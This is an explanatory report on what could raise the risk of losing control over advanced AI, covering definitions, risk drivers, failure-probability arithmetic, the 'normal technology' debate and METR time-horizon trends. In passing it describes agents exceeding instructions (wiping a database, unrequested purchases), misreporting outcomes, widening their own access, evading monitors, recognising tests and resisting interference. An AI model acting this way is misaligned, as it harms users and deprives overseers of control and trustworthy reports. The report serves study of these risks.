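# What could raise the risk of losing control over advanced AI in the next few years

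## What loss of control means and what makes it more likely

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) means that people can no longer direct, limit or stop an AI system and cannot easily regain that ability. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility in the early days of computing. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that it now appears in the European Union's AI Act, California's law SB 53 and China's AI safety governance framework.

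The main pressures that could raise this risk within the next few years are the growing capabilities of AI systems, the money that firms can make or save by giving those systems more to do, and rivalry between companies and between states. Huang and colleagues argue that a full loss of control becomes observable only once it has happened, when prevention may no longer be possible. Any earlier judgement about whether the risk is rising therefore has to rest on indirect evidence.

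### Chatbots and agents

A chatbot responds to a person with text, and the person carries out any action that follows. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. For example, an agent asked to find a cheaper supplier might search the web, open a spreadsheet, run a short program, and use the result to choose its next step. It might repeat this process many times before anyone checks what it has done.

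The same model can run as a chatbot or as an agent, depending on the software around it. A person reading a chatbot's replies acts as a checkpoint even if nobody planned one, but somebody has to build checkpoints for an agent, and every pause for approval takes time. The two also differ in what they can access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, compares a customer service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing. The system with cloud access has opportunities that the chatbot lacks, such as creating new computing resources or copying out a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model.

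### Can people get control back?

Official and expert definitions of loss of control agree on the general idea but differ on how bad things must get. For Bengio and colleagues, AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining it must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out what developers should do under the AI Act, sets a lower bar: people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, from the policy research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), describes situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Neither the Code's definition nor RAND's includes a condition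 about regaining control.

These definitions can classify the same incident differently. In 2025, an AI coding agent wiped a company's live database even though its user had told it to make no changes. Read literally, the Code's definition covers this incident, because the user could not reliably direct the system. The International AI Safety Report's definition does not, because the user regained control easily. Whether RAND's definition covers it depends on what was in the database.

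Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, discuss the same incident and doubt that the Code's drafters meant to include it, because the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the European market. They also found it unclear whether the previous edition of the International AI Safety Report, which required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", would count a case where recovery was possible but very expensive as loss of control. The 2026 edition does count such cases, and Gruetzemacher (2026) bases a plan for responding to loss of control incidents on its wording. A response plan needs a definition that allows for recovery, since there would otherwise be little to plan for.

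Reversibility also marks the most important step on a warning scale from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. In the institute's *Q&A*, one of the scale's developers explains that people can still intervene and correct course at level 3, but may start to lose that ability at level 4.

Writers on AI safety also disagree about how quickly people would lose control. Early writers mostly pictured a threshold at which a system becomes so capable that it either stays under human control or escapes it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts this with a newer view, in which people lose control gradually as they come to depend on AI and are displaced from decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some control even to systems far below superintelligence, and that such cases have existed for a long time. A House of Lords Library briefing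 calls the gradual route passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight because the decisions are too fast or opaque, because they trust the machine too much, or because competitors have already automated. In active loss of control, the system itself undermines oversight. Bengio and colleagues confine their chapter on loss of control to the active kind, as does much of the research. As a result, the passive kind, which is driven mainly by commercial pressure, has been tested less.

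Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which an incident should set off an emergency response, and governments seem unlikely to agree on one while they disagree about what counts as loss of control.

### Three degrees

Stix and colleagues deal with the disagreement by grading events on two scales, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to halt any process it has already started.

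- **Deviation** is low on both scales. OpenAI's agent Operator once bought goods for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. The mistake was annoying, and easy to stop.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one published scenario an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl. People eventually pull the systems offline, but recovery is slow.
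- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The example is human extinction, after which nobody is left to regain anything.

The boundaries come from a review of 130 works. These contained forty scenarios that fitted at least one official or expert definition of loss of control, twelve of them concrete enough to estimate an economic cost. Eight of the twelve fell into the bounded category and four ended in extinction. The researchers separated deviation from bounded loss of control using a threshold that the US government has used for national-level events, about $1.4 billion in today's money. The lowest cost estimate among the twelve scenarios was around $30 billion, about twenty times that threshold. The researchers therefore reserve the term "loss of control" for the upper two degrees, though they accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse.

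They acknowledge a weakness in their grading. Because they used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, their graph cannot distinguish a terrible event that is quickly stopped from a mild one that is impossible to stop. For example, it is unclear where the graph would place an agent that has done little harm so far but that nobody can shut down.

### Inside the system and outside it

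Whether an AI system could cause a loss of control depends partly on its capabilities and its tendencies. The relevant capabilities include planning over many steps, deceiving people, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself to other computers. Its tendencies, called "propensities" in the technical literature, are how it is inclined to use those capabilities. For example, a system might be able to deceive its overseers but rarely do so.

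Stix and colleagues name three remaining factors, which lie outside the system and are chosen by people. The deployment context is what an AI system is used for and in what setting. Affordances are the resources and channels through which it can affect the world, such as internet access or the ability to run code. Permissions are the actions it is authorised to take with those affordances. Stix and colleagues focus on these factors because a firm can already check what its agent has access to, whereas researchers have not agreed which capabilities would make loss of control possible, or how advanced those capabilities would need to be.

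Suppose a firm has an AI agent handle its email. At first the agent can read one inbox of general enquiries and save drafts, and an employee checks each draft before sending it. If the agent writes nonsense, the employee deletes it.

The firm then widens the agent's affordances by connecting it to the outgoing mail server, the customer database and the firm's cloud computing account, while keeping the rule that it may only write drafts. The agent's ordinary work looks the same as before, but more can go wrong. Stix and colleagues note that an agent that can create cloud accounts and manage passwords could allocate computing resources to itself or raise its own level of access. How much the drafts-only rule protects the firm depends on whether software enforces it. The coding agent that wiped the database had been told not to change anything, but it still had the access to do so.

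Employees tire of approving routine replies, so the firm next lets the agent send messages and issue refunds without approval. A mistake now reaches customers before any employee sees it, and a repeated mistake may reach every customer.

Finally, the deployment context changes when the operator of an electricity grid buys the same agent, with the same tools and permissions, to handle messages between its control rooms and repair crews. The model is no more likely to err than before, but a wrong message can now set off failures in connected systems faster than engineers can respond. Stix and colleagues call this a high-stakes context. The stakes depend on the task as well as the industry, so a system that transcribes old documents for an army poses a different risk from one that helps the same army choose targets.

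### Drivers and triggers

A driver is a pressure that changes how likely loss of control is, or how much damage it would do. Widening an agent's role is a driver, and does not by itself cause an accident. A trigger is the fault that starts a particular event. Stix and colleagues call triggers "catalysts" and recognise two.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. It can arise because the stated goal is a poor stand-in for the real one. If a firm rewards its email agent for closing complaints quickly, the agent may learn to tell customers that their problems are solved when they aren't. It can also arise because a system learns the wrong goal during training. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the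 agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

A pure malfunction is a failure not caused by misaligned goals. Users of OpenAI's early GPT-2 and GPT-3 models found that when they asked about one very rare string of characters, the model explained the word "distribute" instead, because it had never learnt to use the string. An email agent with a similar gap might send a confidential file to the wrong address.

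A driver can raise the risk without making faults more common. Wider permissions don't change the email agent's error rate, but they make each error more harmful. Giving it a hundred times as many messages raises the chance that some serious error occurs. Pressure to release a product early can cut short the testing that would have caught the fault. According to Stix and colleagues, a sufficient build-up of these drivers produces a "state of vulnerability", in which a single trigger could be enough to cause loss of control.

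Stix and colleagues also hold that loss of control is implausible without a malfunction of one kind or the other. This fits active loss of control better than passive. If managers hand over decisions one at a time until nobody understands them well enough to take them back, every system may have worked as designed. Stix and colleagues exclude this gradual disempowerment from their scope, so their claim is narrower than it sounds. People could also remove control on purpose, by building a system to resist it or instructing one to do so.

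### Kinds of evidence

A prominent measure of AI capabilities over time is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds a given share of the time, usually half. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. Measurements like this can show a trend in capabilities, but not what an agent will tend to do or what access its owners will give it.

Surveys fill part of that gap by recording what people report doing. Surveys of American adults show general-purpose AI spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did at a comparable stage. But someone who asks a chatbot for recipes and someone who lets an agent pay invoices both count as users, so adoption figures are little help in judging risk unless the questions cover what people allow AI to do.

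Incidents prove that something can happen outside a laboratory. The warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reflects this by rating signs that appear only in research settings at level 1 and isolated incidents in real use at level 2. Incidents can also quickly make a judgement out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* recounts that in July of that year the model-sharing platform Hugging Face found an autonomous agent inside its infrastructure. Incidents do not show how often such events occur, because outsiders learn only of those that somebody noticed and chose to disclose, and rarely know how many similar agents ran without trouble.

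In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies that put a model into a constructed situation and recorded what it did. They checked whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, covered all of it, and would carry over to real use. They rated the evidence overall as "weakly plausible", which is a grade for its quality and direction, not an estimate of probability. The evidence was broadest for strategic deception, while the two available studies on autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. No study did well on carrying over to real use. Perhaps none can for the most dangerous behaviours, since no responsible researcher would let a model try to spread across the open internet. The review covers models only up to mid-2025, more than a year behind the current ones.

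Good behaviour in tests is weak reassurance if models can recognise that they are being tested. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of whether models understand their own situation, and judge that the evidence leans against it. The most rigorous study found against it, and the two that found in its favour could not separate such understanding from memorisation. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because spotting an artificial prompt requires less than a general understanding of one's own situation.

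To make tests more predictive, Huang and colleagues scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a low score on any one lowers the result. The result correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in 400 simulated cases, where failing meant completing a harmful objective without the monitor noticing. Models of similar capability failed at quite different rates, which is good evidence that capability alone does not determine how often a model fails. However, the study shows only that one set of tests can predict another, and it covers only 13 models.

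The remaining kind of evidence is theoretical argument, the only kind that can address systems nobody has built yet. The best-known argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal has reason to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because all of these help it reach the goal. Uuk and colleagues stress that their lukewarm assessment of the tests does not refute this, since the behaviour may appear only in more capable systems. Sceptics reply that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. Theoretical arguments can show how one step would lead to another, but not when loss of control would happen or how likely it is, and they are only as reliable as their premises about what AI systems will be able to do and what people will let them do.

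## The argument that wider deployment leads to loss of control

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues argue that a society that keeps giving more work to increasingly capable AI systems will probably lose control of them. They think the threat could grow significantly in the next couple of years because AI capabilities and the rewards for using them are both rising. They also think loss of control will become very likely at some later, unspecified date. They don't give a probability for either claim.

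The longer-term argument has five premises:

1. AI capabilities keep growing, including those that could help a system escape control.
2. Economic and strategic gains draw AI into uses that are now too complex or too costly for it.
3. Restrictions on what AI systems can access and do wear away, even where people were careful at first.
4. Society therefore enters a state of vulnerability, in which some AI system has, or could get, the capability and access needed to cause loss of control.
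5. Sooner or later a trigger occurs, either misalignment or a pure malfunction.

Loss of control then follows, unless people prevent it indefinitely. Stix and colleagues compare the state of vulnerability to sitting on a powder keg, which is harmless until something lights it.

According to this argument, restrictions on AI gradually weaken because they cost more as AI improves. A rule against an agent releasing its own code costs a software firm little while the code is poor. Once the code is as good as an engineer's, the firm is paying engineers to approve work they rarely change, and a rival without the rule can move faster.

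### Two routes to vulnerability

Stix and colleagues describe a human-led and an AI-led route into a state of vulnerability. On the human-led route, people put an advanced system into a high-stakes setting and give it wide access. They may do this because they misjudge the system, accept more risk in return for more usefulness, or feel they have to keep up with competitors. Nothing has to go wrong with the AI at this stage. Each decision may look reasonable to the person making it, but together the decisions can create a vulnerability that nobody chose.

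On the AI-led route, the system widens its own access, for example by exploiting a security flaw to obtain resources nobody meant it to have. Stix and colleagues also suggest that advanced systems might persuade poorly informed users to grant them more access. This would combine the two routes, since a person would make the decision for reasons the system had supplied.

Under the AI-led route, even a tightly restricted system puts a firm in a state of vulnerability if it could get round its restrictions. The firm therefore can't tell from its list of permissions whether it has reached that state. This is a problem for Stix and colleagues, who recommend managing access precisely because it avoids hard questions about what AI systems can do. They accept that future systems might get round such limits in ways nobody can foresee, and offer their recommendations mainly for the present and near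 future.

### Evidence and assumptions

The premise that capabilities keep growing has the most evidence behind it. Stix and colleagues cite several measurements of progress, including time horizons, and expect the trends to continue. Bengio and colleagues were more cautious in February 2026, and thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate dramatically. A slowdown would delay the predicted loss of control but would not refute the argument, because the argument has no deadline. A permanent plateau below the dangerous level of capability would refute it, but Stix and colleagues say nobody knows where that level is.

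Some evidence also suggests that AI is moving into more demanding uses. Stix and colleagues cite publications on defence and government work from the US Defense Department's AI office, the UK Ministry of Defence and the AI company Anthropic. These show that the move has begun, but not how far it will go.

The erosion of restrictions is largely an assumption, and Stix and colleagues call it one. They argue from incentives that if access is profitable, people will eventually grant it. But societies keep some profitable or useful things off limits for long periods. Stix and colleagues also say that certain uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, should be ruled out whatever the benefits. If such bans held in every setting where a failure could cause loss of control, the human-led route would be closed.

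Stix and colleagues give two reasons for the last premise, that a trigger eventually occurs. Nobody has solved misalignment, and even a perfectly aligned system could malfunction. People usually discover malfunctions only after they happen, so it would be extraordinarily hard to prove in advance that a system will never have one. Stix and colleagues then invoke the precautionary principle to argue that society should assume it is in a world where vulnerability eventually leads to loss of control. That may be a sensible rule for deciding what to do, but it isn't evidence that the outcome is likely. They also observe that most of the pathways in their model end in loss of control. This isn't evidence either, because those pathways could together be less likely than the few that end differently.

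### The chance of at least one failure

Some arithmetic helps in judging the word "eventually". Let a run be one task that an AI agent carries out from start to finish, and let *p* be the chance that a run fails in a way that could trigger loss of control. The chance that the run does not fail is 1 − *p*. If *n* runs are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore:

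1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is one in a million and there are a million runs, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. The expected number of failures, *n* × *p*, is one, but that is an average, so some sets of a million runs would contain two or three failures and others none. With ten million runs the chance of at least one failure rises to 99.995%, and with a hundred thousand it falls to 9.5%.

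Greater reliability doesn't necessarily reduce the total risk, because people may use a more reliable agent more. Suppose a developer halves an agent's failure rate and customers respond by running it four times as often. The expected number of failures doubles. If it rises from one to two, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure rises from about 63% to 86%, even though every customer has a better product. To keep the total risk unchanged, the developer would have to cut the failure rate to a quarter of its original level.

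| Runs | Chance of failure per run | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 4 million | 1 in 2 million | 2 | 86% |
| 4 million | 1 in 4 million | 1 | 63% |
| 4 million | 1 in 40 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Stix and colleagues conclude that, in a state of vulnerability, "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless someone can guarantee that the chance of a trigger is zero. They are right about the long run if that chance stays fixed at any value *p* above zero, because the probability of avoiding failure over *n* deployments, (1 − *p*)^*n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. However, developers can reduce *p* between deployments.

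Let the chances of failure in successive runs be *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on, all below one. The chance that no run ever fails is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…, and whether this is zero depends on whether the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite.

- **If the sum grows without limit, failure is certain.** For any *p*, 1 − *p* is at most e^(−*p*). The chance of getting through *N* runs without a failure is therefore at most e^(−(*p*₁ + … + *p*_N)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows.
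- **If the sum approaches a finite limit, failure is not certain.** After some point, the remaining probabilities add up to less than one half. The chance of any failure in those remaining runs can't be more than that total, so there is a better than even chance that they all succeed. There is also some chance that all the earlier runs succeed, because there are only finitely many of them. Multiplying the two chances gives a number above zero.

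Failure is eventually certain unless the risk per run falls towards zero fast enough. Suppose the first run is safe, and after that the *k*th run fails with probability 1/*k*. The chance of getting through *N* runs without a failure is ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (*N*−1)/*N* = 1/*N*, which approaches zero as *N* grows. If the *k*th run fails with probability 1/*k*² instead, the chance of never failing is one half.

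For a more realistic case, suppose the expected number of failures in the first year is 0.01, and each year use doubles while the failure rate per run falls by 75%. The expected number of failures then halves each year, and the total over all years is 0.02. The chance of any failure is therefore at most 2%, even though no run is perfectly safe. The guarantee of zero risk that Stix and colleagues require is stricter than necessary.

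Still, reliability would have to keep improving faster than use grows, indefinitely. Stix and colleagues point out that a system's capabilities, access and setting can all change while it is in service, and that each change alters the risk. A new model might undo years of improvement. It would also be hard to check that the failure rate was low enough. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million runs without a failure, in conditions that match real use. Customers might be using a different model before the developer finished those runs.

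Over the next few years, the number of AI runs and how often they fail matter more than what would happen eventually. The relevant failure rate is unknown.

### Linked failures and safeguards

The 63% figure holds only if failures are independent, and failures of AI systems often won't be. Copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too. As an extreme case, suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that a model has a flaw that makes all of its million runs fail, and that otherwise none of them do. The expected number of failures is still one, but the chance of any failure drops from 63% to one in a million. People who could easily contain one faulty agent might not be able to contain a million at once.

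Not knowing the failure rate has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a model cannot fail in the relevant way, and a 10% chance that it fails once in every 100,000 runs. The average failure rate is again one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is about 10%, and more runs cannot raise it above 10%. Someone who thinks that a certain kind of failure may be impossible can therefore dispute that it will eventually happen without claiming that AI systems are reliable.

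A misaligned system might also behave well until it had enough access to succeed at something its owners would have stopped. Because its failures would then depend on opportunity rather than chance, a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do next.

A failure also has to get past any safeguards in place. Stix and colleagues argue that a system is unlikely to go through its whole service life without any pure malfunction. That is surely true, as it is of most software, but very few malfunctions could cause a loss of control. Suppose one run in a million fails dangerously, and two independent safeguards each miss one failure in a hundred. Then one run in ten billion leads to disaster, and the chance of a disaster in a million runs is one in 10,000.

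The safeguards may not be independent either. If the agent and the model that monitors it have the same blind spot, the monitor will miss the failures that the blind spot causes. If the second safeguard misses half of what gets past the first, the chance of a disaster in a million runs rises to about one in 200. One failure may also set off others before any safeguard can work.

Stix and colleagues call a loss of control "suspended" if it would happen at some point but has not happened yet, perhaps because safeguards are containing the system. They think a combination of testing, monitoring, limits on what systems can do and emergency plans may be able to keep it suspended indefinitely. But people may not know why nothing has happened. The system might be harmless, the safeguards might be working, or the system might be gradually accumulating resources.

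### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the main opposing view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to change the world. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they dispute that more capable systems must end up with more power. They think people can decide how much power to give AI, and that this decision is the best place to prevent a loss of control.

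Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against the drift into riskier uses partly on history. Factories took nearly forty years to become much more productive with electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, above all where errors are costly, since organisations there need lengthy testing and often face strict regulation. This matters to the argument about repeated runs, because reliability has a better chance of keeping ahead of dangerous uses if those uses grow slowly.

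They also expect firms to keep control of AI out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. A system has to work reliably on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they let it run anything important.

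Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a person needs to approve every action. They write that the person would either approve actions without checking them or lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer methods from other branches of engineering, such as audits, monitoring, actions that people can reverse, and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. Like Stix and colleagues, they also recommend giving each system only the access it needs for its task. The two sides agree on much of what a careful firm should do but disagree about whether firms will keep doing it.

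In September 2025 they went further in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, writing that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and needs no scientific breakthroughs. They also distinguished between releasing a capability and people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

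The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that it excludes military AI. It also concedes that competition might be so intense that firms abandon their usual caution, and that one very large company could do enormous damage before the market punished it. It calls removing people from a process and letting AI do all of it an "ever-present temptation", though it expects the resulting risks to hold firms back.

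The argument from self-interest works best for failures that are frequent and visible. Suppose a firm runs an agent 10,000 times a year, and one run in a million fails dangerously. The firm could expect to wait a hundred years for its first such failure, so its own experience would give it no reason to be careful. A thousand such firms would have about ten of these failures a year. Much of the damage might also fall on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that firms neglect safety when the harm falls on others, and want regulation to make the firms pay. For rare failures, their argument therefore depends on regulators acting in time.

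### Replies and remaining disagreements

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development. The reply argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, but the most aggressive ones will set the pace. Anyone can start using a chatbot at work without waiting for their employer to buy, test and install a new system. The adopters that matter most to the argument are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies in particular face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model as soon as they have built it.

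Averages can mislead because a few careless organisations could account for most of the risk, even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly. A careless user whose agent fails once in a thousand runs can expect ten failures in only 10,000 runs, while a careful user whose agent fails once in a million runs can expect one failure in a million runs.

But a careless user can cause a loss of control only if their agent can do enough damage. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most people use AI for mundane tasks, even in high-risk fields, and that laws and professional rules still govern the important decisions. This is a good reply to arguments based on how many people use AI, but a weaker one to the example of AI companies, where the users are also the developers and outsiders see little of what they do.

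There is a similar gap where an AI system gains access that nobody gave it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay about deliberate misuse published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to go through the slow process of adopting AI. The same would be true of an AI system that broke out of its assigned role. For misuse, they rely instead on making society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find and fix security flaws. They recommend the same defences against misaligned AI in their original essay, but admit that governments have so far done too little of this work.

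The AI Futures Project agrees that control measures are valuable while AI systems are roughly as capable as people, and thinks they could give people time to find something better. It doubts that they would work against systems far more capable than their overseers. It compares the problem to espionage. Ordinary security measures protect an email account from a common criminal, but an intelligence agency must also check that its own staff are not working for the enemy. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes many of the same points with another year's evidence.

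Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. As with a model that may be unable to fail, the long-run chance of failure cannot exceed the chance that the danger is real. The AI Futures Project objects that uncertainty is no reason to treat a risk as zero, and draws a comparison with early 2020, when some people thought a coronavirus pandemic was too speculative to prepare for. Narayanan and Kapoor do want governments to prepare, but mostly through measures that would be useful whether or not the danger is real.

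The two sides disagree most deeply about AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project expects this within two to ten years of its 2025 reply, and thinks it would produce systems capable enough to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of those obstacles lie outside the AI system, in laws, organisations and the time that real-world experiments take, so a better-designed system would not remove them. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does come to improve itself in this way.

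## How long a task AI agents can complete

The first premise in Stix and colleagues' argument is that AI capabilities keep growing. The best-known evidence for this comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR measures how long a task AI agents can complete and plots this against each model's release date. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it was unclear what rising scores on other tests meant in practice.

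METR expects an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### How METR measures a time horizon

According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. AI agents get the same instructions and generally the same tools, and METR runs each agent six times on every task. Software scores the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.

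METR then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a person needs for a task and *p* is the agent's chance of completing it, the curve is:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The fraction *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of success. The number α is higher for a more capable agent, and β is higher if success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, doubling the length of a task always has the same effect on the odds, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

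Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at tasks of each of five lengths:

| Time a person needs | Successes in 100 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94 | 94% |
| 16 minutes | 83 | 80% |
| 64 minutes | 44 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (about 4 hours) | 23 | 20% |
| 1,024 minutes (about 17 hours) | 6 | 6% |

On the best-fitting curve, β is about 0.69, so the odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length. The odds are even for a 64-minute task and four to one for a 16-minute task, so the agent's 50% horizon is 64 minutes and its 80% horizon is 16 minutes.

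Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised may want a higher success rate than that. If the same curve held for very short tasks, this agent's 99% horizon would be about 39 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for someone who knows the project well. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one at the same time.

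An agent with a 50% success rate can have a much better chance at some tasks than at others. METR first estimated that GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running an agent again after it fails therefore often doesn't help.

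### Growth since 2019

METR's first results, published in March 2025, showed that the longest horizon among leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or about 4.3 months. On the expanded set, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of three and a half minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of five hours and 20 minutes.

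A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year:

| Measurement | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| First results, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 2.9 months | 17-fold |

A one-hour horizon would grow to a 40-hour working week in just over three years at the first rate and just under two years at the second.

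Part of the difference between the first two rates comes from the change in tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty. METR's 95% confidence interval for the new doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which corresponds to horizons growing about fivefold to elevenfold a year.

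Models then became too capable for the test to measure precisely. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she raised her guess to more than 100 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range that covers more than a year of progress even at the faster rate. The test contained only 19 software engineering tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model had solved 14 of them at least once, so few remaining tasks could show how much better it was than its predecessors. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

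METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities needed for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth in a year. Reaching a working week is not itself a sign that growth has sped up, because an agent with a horizon of 12 hours in early February would have reached 40 hours by late September at the rate METR measured in January.

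### Work that needs judgement

Nearly all of these results come from tasks with a clear goal and an answer that software can check. AI companies can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, a method called reinforcement learning. This method is harder to use when nobody can quickly tell whether the work is good, as when a researcher chooses what to study next.

The November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". Models were also worse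 than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried something similar with tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

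The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap between tests and real work is enormous. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used benchmark scores to estimate that the leading models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. He found that this was 133 times the horizon of about 12 minutes in OpenAI's data on how well its models do the work its own employees give them. The 26.7 hours is Naam's extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and it may be too high. But even a quarter of it would be more than 30 times OpenAI's figure.

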